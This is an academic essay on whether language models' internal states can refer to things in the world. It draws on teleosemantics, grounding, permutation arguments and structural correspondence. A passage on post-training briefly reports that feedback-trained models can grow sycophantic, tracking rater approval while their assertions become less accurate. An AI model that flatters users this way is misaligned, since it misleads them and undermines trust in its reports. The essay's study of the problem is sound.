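On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped past animals to survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a state whose function is to track gold malfunctions when it responds to pyrite. It may even malfunction most of the time. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less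 harm than a missed predator.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea developed this idea in different ways. When something small and dark crosses a frog's view, a neural state makes the frog snap, and Millikan and Neander disagree about what that state represents. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and flies were food. Millikan looks at the parts of the animal that use the state. They can feed the frog only if food is there, so on her theory the state represents food. Neander looks at what selection shaped the visual system to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving. If an experimenter throws a lead pellet past the frog, the state is wrong on Millikan's theory but right on Neander's. Shea asks which content best explains how a system reliably brings about the outcomes that evolution or learning has reinforced. He explicitly allows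 learning from feedback to establish functions, so a system doesn't need ancestors to have them.

### How training could play the part of selection

During pretraining, the network assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and its loss on that token is *L* = −log *p*. The training algorithm then changes each weight *w* a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

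Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is how much the loss would change per small increase in the weight, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the passage about the brassy lump goes on to call it "pyrite", and the network gave that word a probability of 0.1. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 2.3. If less activity in GOLD would have made "pyrite" more likely, the update will tend to make GOLD respond less to words such as "shatters" or "greenish-black", or to reduce its influence on the output. If the network raises the probability to 0.4 on a similar passage later, the loss is 0.9.

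Over billions of training steps, a pattern tends to survive if its activity reduces the loss. A teleosemanticist can therefore say that the pattern is there because of what it did, which is the kind of explanation the theory needs. Training differs from natural selection, because no population of networks competes to reproduce, and the algorithm calculates which change will help instead of trying changes at random. But the same is true of much animal learning, which Shea's theory covers. A more serious caution is that some patterns in a trained network will be by-products, like the noise of the heart, so finding a pattern doesn't establish that it has a function.

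### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it stands for, could solve Harnad's problem. The other four connect representations with further representations or with a store of knowledge whose own meaning needs explaining. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding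 could solve the problem, but thinks it remains unsolved.

One of the four is sensorimotor grounding, which connects words with perception and movement. To show that it isn't enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's state for "football" would be richly connected with images of pitches and the sensation of kicking. But the network would receive only recordings, just as a language model receives only text, so we would still need to explain what connects its states with actual footballs. The recordings carry far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

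The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state stands in appropriate causal and informational relations to something in the world.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Gold influences the model only through what people write, but an indirect connection doesn't prevent reference, as in Putnam's division of linguistic labour. The second condition is harder to meet, because a pattern can carry information about gold without having the function of doing so.

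### Functions about words

Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that a pure language model can't represent the concrete things people talk about, because it performs only linguistic tasks. Predicting the next word gives its states functions that concern words. If the model predicts "gold" and the next word in the text is "gold", it has succeeded at its task, even if the text describes a lump that wasn't gold.

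The update rule supports this objection. The loss depends only on the tokens and the network's probabilities, so the same text changes the weights in the same way whether its author had seen gold, had mistaken pyrite for gold, or was writing a novel. By contrast, a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, so the presence of actual food affects which frogs survive. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, reports a similar conclusion by Ruyant, who argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions rather than the world.

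Word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers for words, fit Butlin's objection best. Word2vec, a 2013 system that learned them by training a small network to predict missing words, gives "bank" the same list whether the text is about rivers or money. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites a proof by Levy and Goldberg that one version of this training implicitly breaks down a large table of associations between words and contexts. The measure of association is pointwise mutual information:

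PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) · *p*(*c*)) ]

If "gold" and "ring" each occur in 1 per cent of short stretches of text, they would occur together by chance in 0.01 per cent. If they occur together in 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Facts like this about words are enough to explain why training gave "gold" the numbers it did. The embeddings are also useful for other tasks, such as translation, which Grindrod takes as partial support for the hypothesis that a word's distribution across texts can represent its meaning. But their usefulness for translation doesn't show that training gave the embedding of "gold" the function of carrying information about metals.

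A language model has many more things that could carry content than Word2vec does. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Fintan Mallory (2026) assumes that training can lead networks to represent their training data, or more general features of those data, and asks what the vehicles of representation are. The answer matters here because different parts of one network may have different functions. The list of numbers a model starts with when it processes "gold" is much like a word embedding. Twenty layers later, an activation vector that combines information from "shatters" and "streak" could have the function of tracking which mineral the passage is about.

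### Functions about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that next-token prediction is a language model's immediate task, or proximate function. They argue that a state inside the model can also have an ultimate function, a broader goal that it serves by helping with prediction. In the same way, a frog's visual neurons immediately help move its tongue and ultimately help feed the frog.

They argue cautiously that pretraining alone can sometimes establish functions about the world. Each situation can be described in many ways. A network could memorise thousands of sentences about brittle yellow lumps, but it would use its weights more efficiently by tracking which mineral each passage describes and working out the wording from that. Training therefore favours states that track the underlying situation. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the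 board game Othello from lists of moves. Its internal states turned out to encode the board. They think this probably happens in ordinary language models only in limited domains.

Reynolds points out that Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves completely determine the position, whereas nothing in a prospector's letter determines what is in his bag. A network that learns to track the mineral in the letter learns to track what the letter describes, and it would have learned the same thing from a good forgery. This is a reason not to treat GOLD as a detector of actual gold, but GOLD can still be about gold, since the metal in a novel about a gold rush is the same metal that prospectors dig up.

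Coelho Mollo and Millière have more confidence in post-training. In their simplest example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and less falsehood, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred answers more likely. If the judges prefer "That lump is pyrite" to "That lump is gold", the states that contributed to the preferred answer become more influential. Because success now depends on facts about the world, these states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

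Butlin wouldn't object to this in principle, since he allowed that chatbots, unlike pure language models, may perform tasks concerning the non-linguistic world. But it is unclear whether learning from judges' feedback is such a task. The algorithm receives the judges' preferences and not the facts, just as it earlier received only the tokens. If a judge mistakes pyrite for gold, the update strengthens the wrong answer. Reynolds describes how a model can become very good at tracking what raters approve of while its assertions become less accurate. His clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

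A teleosemanticist could reply that the explanation of a state's survival can go back further than the judges' preferences. If the judges preferred the answer because they had looked up the streak test, and the books are right about that test because people rubbed pyrite on tiles, then facts about pyrite help explain why the state survived. If the judges merely liked the answer's confident tone, those facts don't help explain the state's survival. So knowing that a system was "trained on human feedback" isn't enough to establish a function about the world. We would also have to know what the judges had checked, and in which domains.

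Other training methods depend less on anyone's opinion. Developers can reward a model when its program passes a set of tests or when a proof checker accepts its proof, so the weights depend directly on whether the program works. In a post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models whose training combines images, language and records of movement. They argue that at least some of these models' internal states survive because they help to choose actions that change the world in a particular way. The case for a function about gold would be much stronger for a robot that had to sort real ore, and whose developers corrected it using a chemical assay, than for a chatbot whose judges only read its answers.

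An individual pattern such as GOLD may have formed during pretraining and come through post-training almost unchanged. Preference training usually includes a constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and only a small part of the feedback is likely to concern minerals. Whether GOLD then has a new function depends on whether accuracy about gold helped preserve it, and we can't determine that from the accuracy of the model as a whole.

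In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested that a prompt can establish a function without changing any weights. If a user lists a few colour words with their red, green and blue values in a prompt and asks for the values of "cyan", the standard for a successful answer depends on the colour cyan. They cited evidence that the network processes such examples in a way that resembles training. Such a function would last only as long as the prompt. But nothing in the prompt keeps the successful states and removes the unsuccessful ones, so this is harder to see as a history of selection.

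### Meaningful words without meaningful states

Grindrod doubts that language models can be sources of mental content, but argues that their words can have meaning anyway. People who ask whether a model's output means anything usually apply a theory of thoughts. Grindrod instead applies two theories of language, one from Gareth Evans and one from Millikan, because a word's meaning depends on an existing linguistic system in a way that a thought's content does not.

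In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans distinguished two groups of people who use a name. Producers know the name's bearer and add new information about it to the practice of using the name. Consumers have never met the bearer and rely on the producers. On Grindrod's reading, a language model can use a name meaningfully as a consumer but can't be a producer. On this reading, a model can discuss Peano, but it can't help to keep the name attached to him, however many sentences it writes about him.

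Millikan's theory of language applies the idea of function to words. People keep using the word "gold" because it helps speakers and hearers coordinate, for example when one asks for a gold ring and the other fetches it. Millikan calls this the word's stabilising function. A model's "gold" is a further copy of the word, so it could have the same function whatever is going on inside the model. Reynolds comments that training on text arguably preserves the effects of this coordination without the coordination itself, since a finished model is not corrected when a hearer fetches the wrong ring.

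Like the earlier arguments about inherited reference, Grindrod's approach applies to a model's words and leaves open what GOLD represents.

### Content and correction

A system can have the function of tracking gold without having any means of noticing when it has failed. Reynolds separates the two. A laboratory can produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" from a calibrated instrument, while a language model can produce it because numbers of about that size are common in such reports. The two sentences have the same truth conditions, but if the amount of lead changed, only the laboratory's sentence would change with it.

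Reynolds says that a system has corrective control when it can detect and repair a new error. This has five requirements: information about the target must reach the system, the system must be able to register a discrepancy, the check must not simply repeat the original mistake, the discrepancy must be specific enough to act on, and the system must be able to act on it in time. Here the system includes any tools, records or human reviewers connected to the model. A chatbot asked to check its own verdict on the brassy lump may fail the third requirement, because the pattern that misled it can mislead it again. Connecting the chatbot to an assay machine would supply an independent check.

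Reynolds doesn't offer this as a theory of content, and he leaves open whether models refer. But his distinction affects what we can infer from behaviour. If a model keeps calling pyrite "gold", we can't conclude that its concept includes pyrite, because it may have a concept of gold and no way to discover its mistake. And if the assay machine detected the model's errors, the model's success in correcting them doesn't show what its own states represent.

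### A duplicate produced by chance

Externalists already accept that identical networks with different histories could differ in content. A system with no relevant history is a harder case for a theory based on history. Donald Davidson's example was Swampman, an exact copy of him that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models. One network goes through pretraining and post-training in the normal way. A second is never trained, but its random initial weights happen to be identical to the trained network's.

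Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the chance duplicate represents nothing. No facts about gold influenced its weights, and no selection process gave its states a function, so there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. They add that even a little further training would begin to give it functions.

This is hard to accept if we want content to explain behaviour. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks. If we asked both to identify a thousand mineral samples, they would give the same answers and get the same number right. It seems strange to say that one network mistook pyrite for gold while the other made no mistake because it had no concept of gold to misapply.

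The best reply is that content explains why a system has states so well suited to a task, while the numbers in the network already explain its next output. The trained network has these states because tracking minerals helped during training, whereas the duplicate has them only by luck. This reply is reasonable, but the difference in content that teleosemantics finds between the two networks is of no use to anyone who wants to read a model's concepts to predict what it will do, because the networks are equivalent for that purpose.

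Ordinary copies don't raise this problem. When a company copies a model to a thousand servers, each copy has its weights because of the original's training, so it can have the same functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a second case that is closer to real decisions about models. One network acquires its weights through pretraining and post-training, while another reaches the same weights by luck through pretraining alone. They conclude that the second network's states have only the functions that pretraining can establish. Similarly, two companies might produce patterns that behave alike, one using feedback that experts had checked and the other using feedback from people who were guessing. On a teleosemantic theory, the patterns could differ in content, and the evidence would be in the companies' training records, not in the networks.

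### Contents that never came apart

Function can solve the disjunction problem when training included cases that separate the candidate contents. Suppose GOLD was active on 400 of the 500 pyrite passages halfway through training and on only 100 at the end, because its activity there kept making the wrong words more likely. On the simple causal theory, the remaining 100 activations make pyrite part of GOLD's content. A teleosemanticist can treat them as failures that training hadn't yet removed, since training worked against responding to pyrite.

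Suppose the corpus had never mentioned pyrite. Every passage that favoured tracking gold would have equally favoured tracking brassy yellow metal, and each update to the weights would have been the same under either description. The history of selection would then give no reason to prefer one content to the other. Real corpora do mention pyrite, but there will be other pairs they don't distinguish. For example, tungsten has almost the same density as gold, and forgers have put it inside gold-plated bars. Authors who never discovered the fraud wrote about those bars as gold, and the training text includes what they wrote.

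Different versions of teleosemantics would resolve such cases differently, as they do with the frog. A follower of Neander would ask what the pattern was shaped to respond to, which for a text-only network seems to be certain combinations of words. A follower of Millikan would ask what had to be true for the later layers that use the pattern to do their job. If the job is predicting tokens, the answer again concerns words. If the job is to produce true sentences containing the word "gold", success depends on what "gold" means in English, and calling a tungsten bar gold is an error even though every judge would have approved it. This last answer gives the content most people would want, but that content comes from the reference of the public word, not from the training history alone.

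Coelho Mollo and Millière think that philosophers worry too much about making content fully determinate, and that a theory of representation should be judged, like other scientific theories, by what it explains. This standard is fair for explaining past success, since "gold" and "brassy yellow metal" explain equally well the success of a system that has never encountered pyrite. It is less helpful to someone about to put the system in charge of buying metal, because the two contents differ over pyrite, which a future delivery might contain. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Cappelen and Dever, take seriously the possibility that neither description is right because the system's contents don't match any human concept.

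A developer could add pyrite and tungsten to the training data and reward the system for telling them from gold. This would give the pattern a more definite function from then on, but it wouldn't reveal which content the pattern had before, because the new training would help determine the answer.

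## Proofs that conceptual role leaves reference open

According to conceptual-role theories, a state's content depends on how it now interacts with the system's other states, not on how the system was trained. A trained network and an identical one that arose by chance would therefore have the same concepts. The word "and" is the standard example. Someone who accepts "The ring is gold" and "The coin is silver" can infer "The ring is gold and the coin is silver", and can infer either part from the whole. On a conceptual-role theory, any symbol a system uses according to these rules means "and", wherever the symbol came from.

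Some sets of rules fail to give a symbol a meaning. Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", whose rules let a reasoner infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", and so infer any claim from any other. Chalmers replies that nobody could have such a concept, because the inferences that make up a concept must be justifiable without observation, and tonk's are not.

### From "and" to language models

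*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) extends this account to ordinary words. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a person who understands "postage stamp" can't have considered everything the term could apply to, such as stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or pheromones that intelligent ants put on their letters. People can classify these cases because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts but not others.

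They think a language model has acquired part of the concept of a postage stamp once it assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that the letters can be delivered. They conclude that we can't work out what a model's states mean from its architecture, training data and objective, and that we have to examine how the states relate to each other. They think a model could learn these relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, just as a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. As evidence, they cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text arrange colour words similarly to how human perception arranges colours.

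This is a good reply to the claim that a model's states mean nothing. The octopus that intercepted the islanders' messages could have a concept of a coconut without knowing what one looks like, just as people had a concept of water before they knew that it is H2O. It is less clear that the reply helps with reference. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relationships between concepts "allows you to determine the reference". But an inference connects one mental state with another, while reference connects a mental state with something in the world. Chalmers regards this gap as a large problem for theories that explain all content by inference. A series of proofs, the first almost a century old, shows how far the relationships between concepts leave reference open.

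### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. On this view, knowing the structure of some things means knowing that some relation or other arranges them in a certain pattern. Newman pointed out that this is hardly any knowledge. If someone tells us that three unknown objects stand in some relation that puts them in order, we learn only that there are three of them, because we can put any three objects in order by listing them.

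*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) explains how the same difficulty affects theories of reference. Suppose a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name refers to the murderer because the detective's other words already refer to things. He could also introduce two names together, by saying that Jack did this, Jill did that, and the two are related in a certain way. Lewis uses the name "global descriptivism" for the view that every word in the language is introduced like this. No older words would then be left to connect the theory with the world, except perhaps logical words such as "and" and "something".

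We can write the whole theory as *T*(GOLD, PYRITE, SCRATCHES, …). If these terms refer to whatever makes the theory true, the theory says no more than this:

There are some *X*, *Y*, *R*, … such that *T*(*X*, *Y*, *R*, …)

If the theory is consistent and the world contains the right number of things, many choices of *X*, *Y* and *R* will make it true. A pure conceptual-role theory of an AI system is in the same position, because it replaces every symbol with a place in a pattern, to be filled by something in the world.

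### Three objects and one relation

Hilary Putnam, in *Realism and Reason*, used a similar result to argue that a theory that passed every possible test could not be false. His simplest argument uses a permutation, which is a reshuffling that sends each object to exactly one object and no two to the same one. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives the example of reinterpreting "cat" so that it applies to cherries. True sentences about cats stay true if we reinterpret the other words to match.

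An imaginary world contains only a gold nugget, a lump of pyrite and a diamond. The diamond scratches the other two, and the pyrite scratches the nugget. A system has a name for each object and one symbol for the scratching relation. We now map the nugget to the pyrite, the pyrite to the diamond, and the diamond to the nugget.

| Symbol | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
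| NUGGET | the nugget | the lump |
| LUMP | the lump | the diamond |
| DIAMOND | the diamond | the nugget |
| SCRATCHES | diamond → lump, diamond → nugget, lump → nugget | nugget → diamond, nugget → lump, diamond → lump |

The last row lists the pairs of objects to which the relation applies. We get the permuted pairs by replacing each object in the ordinary pairs with the object the permutation sends it to. Every symbol now stands for something different.

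The sentence "LUMP SCRATCHES NUGGET" is true on the ordinary interpretation because the lump scratches the nugget. On the permuted interpretation, LUMP refers to the diamond and NUGGET refers to the lump. The sentence is still true because the pair "diamond → lump" is on the new list. "NUGGET SCRATCHES LUMP" is false on the ordinary interpretation. It is also false on the permuted one, because the pair "lump → diamond" isn't on the new list. Nine sentences have this simple form, and the same three are true on both interpretations.

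If π is the permutation and *I* is the ordinary interpretation, the permuted interpretation *I*′ is:

*I*′(name) = π(*I*(name))

*I*′(SCRATCHES) = all pairs (π(*x*), π(*y*)) such that (*x*, *y*) is in *I*(SCRATCHES)

The proof that every sentence keeps its truth value has three steps.

1. A simple sentence is true if the pair of objects it names is on the list for SCRATCHES. The permutation changes the named objects and the list in the same way, so a pair is on the new list exactly when the original pair was on the old one.
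2. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, which hasn't changed.
3. "Something scratches everything else" was true because of the diamond. It is now true because of the nugget, which has taken the diamond's place. In general, if some object met a condition before, the object that replaced it meets the condition now, and the reverse also holds.

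Longer sentences are built from these parts, so they keep their truth values too. The proof does not depend on the number of objects or relations. Ten objects have more than 3.6 million permutations. An inference that never leads from truth to falsehood on one interpretation also never does so on the other. The system's concepts therefore have the same conceptual roles on both interpretations.

We can extend the permutation to other possible situations. We stipulate that the diamond bears the new relation to the lump in exactly those situations where the lump scratches the nugget, and do the same for every other pair. Each sentence is then true in the same situations as before, although every word in it has a new referent. This answers the objection that the permuted relation is just a list, whereas scratching is a relation that could have held between other things.

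In that version, the indeterminacy would do no practical harm, because a goal that the system expresses with one of these sentences would be achieved in the same situations whichever interpretation we chose. But we could also replace the three minerals with three cities, Tokyo, Paris and Lyon, and interpret SCRATCHES as "has more inhabitants than". Every sentence would again keep its truth value, but "LUMP SCRATCHES NUGGET" would now be about the populations of Paris and Lyon, and so would a goal expressed with it.

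In *The Content of Inference*, Kuhn (2024) uses replacements of this kind to extend an argument by Mendelovici and Bourget. He concludes that inferential roles determine only the meanings of logical words and the number of things under discussion. Adding probabilities doesn't settle any more than this, because if the system gives "LUMP SCRATCHES NUGGET" a probability of 0.9, we can assign the same 0.9 to the claim about Paris and Lyon.

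### What this means for a network's internal relations

Suppose researchers had a complete record of how a language model's internal states affect one another, including every distance between its activation vectors, but no record of its inputs or outputs. If Kuhn is right, they could not tell whether the states were about minerals or cities. They could discover that two states are closely related, or that one tends to suppress the other, but they would need some further fact to determine what either state refers to.

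One result that Piantadosi and Hill cite seems to count against this. In 2017 Lample and colleagues aligned word representations from different languages, and translated between the languages, without being told which words had the same meaning. Relations between words were apparently enough to match them. But both sides consisted of vectors with distances between them, so the researchers already knew which relation on one side corresponded to which on the other. Nobody has specified which relation between things in the world a network's distances should match, and Newman's problem arises because we are free to choose one.

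The proofs still allow conceptual role to rule out some interpretations, but only if another concept's reference is already fixed. Suppose something other than conceptual role has established that PYRITE refers to pyrite, and the model reliably infers "x is not GOLD" from "x is PYRITE". If that inference never leads from truth to falsehood, GOLD can't refer to gold-or-pyrite, the interpretation that caused so much trouble for causal theories.

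Kuhn himself instead rejects the assumption that content consists in referring to things, and identifies content with rules of inference. He does so because he finds it obvious that a chess computer's internal states represent something about chess because of how they interact. He thinks its state for the queen would still represent part of a chess game even if engineers connected the computer to a converter that let it play noughts and crosses. His view allows the states to have meaning, but it doesn't settle whether a state called GOLD applies to a particular lump. To settle that, Kuhn allows the rules to extend to things outside the system, so his theory would also need facts about how the system is connected to the world.

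### Natural kinds as referents

Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might refer to cherries. According to PhilPapers, he used the absurdity of this result to argue against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is the way it is independently of our theories. Lewis wanted to keep realism, and concluded that something besides fit with our theory must constrain reference.

Lewis's proposal is now called reference magnetism. Some classes of things, such as all the silver there is, share an objective nature, while others are miscellaneous collections. On his proposal, classes that share an objective nature are more eligible to be referents, and the correct interpretation best balances eligibility with making the theory true. Eligibility comes in degrees: silver things form a more eligible class than metal things, and metal things a more eligible class than green things. Even an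 object made up of the coffee in his cup, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe can be a referent, since Lewis refers to it by describing it, but it is a poor referent for a word that could refer to something more eligible.

In the three-object world, the proposal favours the ordinary interpretation. Scratching depends on hardness, a real physical difference between the minerals, while nothing unifies the permuted relation except the way we constructed it. The proposal also favours the chemical element over the class that includes both gold and pyrite. It does less to exclude the three cities, because population is a fairly natural way to order cities, even if hardness is more natural.

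Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, doubts that naturalness constrains reference independently of what speakers think. The pull towards natural kinds is strong for "mass", weaker for "weight" and weaker still for "Canberra", and these differences follow our own attitudes to the words. People who know the chemistry of gold and pyrite judge that "gold" refers only to the element. This suggests that being a natural kind is part of what they mean by "gold", though it doesn't settle whether naturalness could ever overrule such a judgement. If Chalmers is right, we can't assume that naturalness constrains what a language model's concepts refer to. A model might use GOLD to predict which passages mention bright yellow objects, without treating it as the name of a natural kind. Saying that GOLD refers to the element because the element is more natural would then make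 the model's concept look more like ours than it is.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam had a general answer to any proposal of this kind, such as the proposal that a name must refer to whatever causes the system to use it. He replied that the proposal is just another sentence in our theory, and that a permutation can make it true along with the rest. In the three-object world, suppose that the nugget causes the system to use NUGGET, and that the system accepts the sentence "NUGGET refers to the thing that causes NUGGET". On the permuted interpretation, NUGGET refers to the lump. If we also reinterpret "causes" as a relation that the lump bears to the symbol whenever the nugget causes the system to use it, the sentence comes out true, so it does not rule out the permuted interpretation.

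Lewis answers that this misunderstands the constraint. The referent of the name has to be the thing that actually causes the system to use it, and making a sentence about causation true doesn't meet that requirement. The lump doesn't cause the system to use NUGGET, so the permuted interpretation fails, whatever sentences the system accepts. Similarly, training a language model to write "My concept of gold is causally connected to gold" adds a sentence to what it accepts, whereas connecting it to a machine that assays metal changes the causal facts.

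Putnam could then ask how the word "causes" in Lewis's answer got its reference. Lewis admits that a defender of the constraint can't win this exchange, because the challenger can question the words in every new answer. But he adds that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". If causal connections determine reference, they also determine what "causes" refers to, and someone who says so can be right without being able to persuade a sceptic.

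Lewis's answer succeeds, but it shows only that a constraint of this kind is possible, not whether the right one is causal, based on naturalness, or something else. Lewis thinks Putnam's argument is tempting because we imagine that we decide how our words refer. If reference depended only on such decisions, they would be more theory, and we could reinterpret them like everything else. So a system can't establish what all its concepts refer to just by stating, or even sincerely intending, that they refer to certain things, and this matters for any theory that relies on the system's own judgement.

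### Structural correspondence

A map of a city resembles the city in a useful way, because places that are close together in the city are close together on the map. Many philosophers of cognitive science think that some internal states represent the world like this, through a structural correspondence, which is a mapping from internal states to things that preserves some pattern of relations between them. Place cells in a rat's brain are a well-known example. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of navigation, rats use this pattern to plan routes.

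Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether this account could apply to text-only models. He accepts that a correspondence is not enough by itself because, as Newman argued, we can find one between almost any two things if we have enough freedom in choosing relations. Williams says the system must also exploit the correspondence, and he divides this requirement into two conditions.

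The first condition is that the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. The neurons in someone's brain might differ slightly in colour, and by luck the differences might match something in the environment. But nothing in the brain responds to their colour, so the match represents nothing. Williams finds some evidence that language models meet this condition in a 2024 study by Merullo and colleagues. They extracted the vector that a model added when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and inserted it when the model was processing other countries. This often led the model towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China or Mogadishu for Somalia, though in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

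The second condition is that the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. This condition is harder to apply to text-only models, because their states may correspond both to the world and to patterns in what people write about it. To separate the two, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

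Williams thinks a model's training determines which task it has, but not what its states represent. A model trained only to predict text might represent the real capitals as a step towards its predictions. To test this, he suggests that researchers adjust a model's internal geometry to match more closely either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that occur together most often in text, which might include Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. Whichever adjustment improves the model's performance more should show which correspondence the model exploits.

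The closest study Williams finds is by Chen and colleagues, who altered two models' internal representations of where cities are. Moving a representation away from the city's true location made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving it towards the true location helped slightly. But both models had been trained only to predict text, so he argues that the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text, not how accurate their geography was. The researchers also didn't compare the effect with that of changing a correspondence to word patterns. Their results show that the models use something related to location, but not whether it represents places or the way people write about them.

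This account answers the permutation argument by appealing to the system's task. The structure of the internal states for the three minerals corresponds equally well to the order of hardness and to the permuted relation. But if the system has to choose a tool that will scratch a sample, its success depends on hardness. For a text-only model, we must therefore ask again which tasks its training gave it.

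### Interpretivism

Interpretivists hold that a system's states have whatever contents make the best sense of what the system does. According to Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, Lewis's first work on the subject, *Radical Interpretation* (1974), began as a response to Donald Davidson, another leading interpretivist. In the most familiar version of the view, people have the beliefs and desires that make their actions rational: roughly, the actions would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Many interpretivists add a principle of charity, which favours interpretations on which most of the beliefs are true.

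Suppose a purchasing system places order A, which brings the nugget to the vault. The obvious interpretation is that the system wants the nugget in the vault and believes that order A will bring it there. A second interpretation swaps the nugget and the lump of pyrite throughout, so that the system wants the lump in the vault and believes that order A will bring it there. Placing the order is just as rational on this interpretation. Charity seems to count against it because the belief is false, but we can also reinterpret "brings" as a relation that holds between order A and the lump whenever the order brings the nugget, and reinterpret "in the vault" in the same way. The belief is then true, the action is rational, and delivering the nugget satisfies the desire.

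Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, calls this underdetermination a huge problem for the traditional theory and notes that it has often persisted when philosophers added further constraints. Interpretivism and conceptual-role theories share the problem. An interpreter looks for contents that make a system's reasoning rational, and a conceptual-role theorist looks for contents that make its inferences valid, but permuting the referents preserves both rationality and validity.

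Partly to avoid this problem, Robbie Williams built his interpretivist theory on Neander's teleological one, which fixes the contents of perceptions and actions first. But he finds that this still leaves too much open, because people perceive and act on only what is fairly close to them, a region he calls a bubble. An interpreter could therefore keep reference the same inside the bubble and permute it outside. To solve this Bubble Puzzle, he requires the correct interpretation to make people rational in a richer sense, which includes drawing sensible conclusions from evidence and having sensible moral views.

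Chalmers thinks the extra requirement is unnecessary. Suppose a thinker can perceive objects up to 100 metres away, and can perceive the relation of being one metre apart. If the thinker can also use this relation in thought, they can combine it with numbers to think about an object 200 metres away. Since the relation has the same content within and beyond the range of perception, a permutation of distant objects would change the truth of thoughts about how far away they are.

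### What a text-only model could start from

In the example of the three minerals, suppose some causal or functional link establishes that SCRATCHES refers to scratching, and the system accepts that DIAMOND scratches LUMP and that LUMP scratches NUGGET. There are 27 ways to assign the three objects to the three names, if two names can share an object, but only one makes both sentences true. So fixing one relation, together with the sentences the system accepts, determines what all three names refer to. Fixing a single name does much less. If we know only that DIAMOND refers to the diamond, we can still swap the lump and the nugget and adjust the relation to match.

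This is how a two-tiered theory is supposed to work. Something outside the network of inferences fixes what the first tier refers to, and inferential links to that tier fix the rest. Kuhn objects that the first tier then determines all reference by itself. That isn't true in the three-object world, at least, because whether LUMP names the pyrite or the gold depends on which sentences the system accepts as well as on the fixed relation.

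Philosophers disagree about what belongs in the first tier. Robbie Williams puts perceptions and actions there, while Adam Pautz and Angela Mendelovici put conscious experience. Chalmers's suggested list of basic concepts includes logical and mathematical concepts, space and time, colour, consciousness, laws of nature, and indexicals such as "I" and "now". He thinks that many of them depend on direct acquaintance, probably through conscious experience, and that others, such as logical concepts, may depend on their general role in reasoning. A text-only model cannot perceive space or colour, and we don't know whether it has any experience, so most of this list is unavailable to it or in doubt.

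A language model's clearest causal links are with tokens. The word "gold" in a prompt directly affects the model's activations, and the model can produce the word in its output, so a concept of the word could have a fixed reference. But this is an extreme case of the Bubble Puzzle, with only text inside the bubble, so we could permute everything else in the world while leaving every token fixed.

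The description "whatever people call 'gold'" doesn't by itself fix what the model's concept of gold refers to. Chalmers allows a similar description for people who defer to their community, such as Burge's patient with arthritis. But the description uses the concepts of people and of calling something by a name, and neither people nor their acts of naming are tokens, so we can permute the referents of these concepts too unless something else has fixed them. If the connection with human usage itself determines the reference, as inheritance theories of words propose, that connection is an external constraint in Lewis's sense, and the model doesn't need to have a thought about it.

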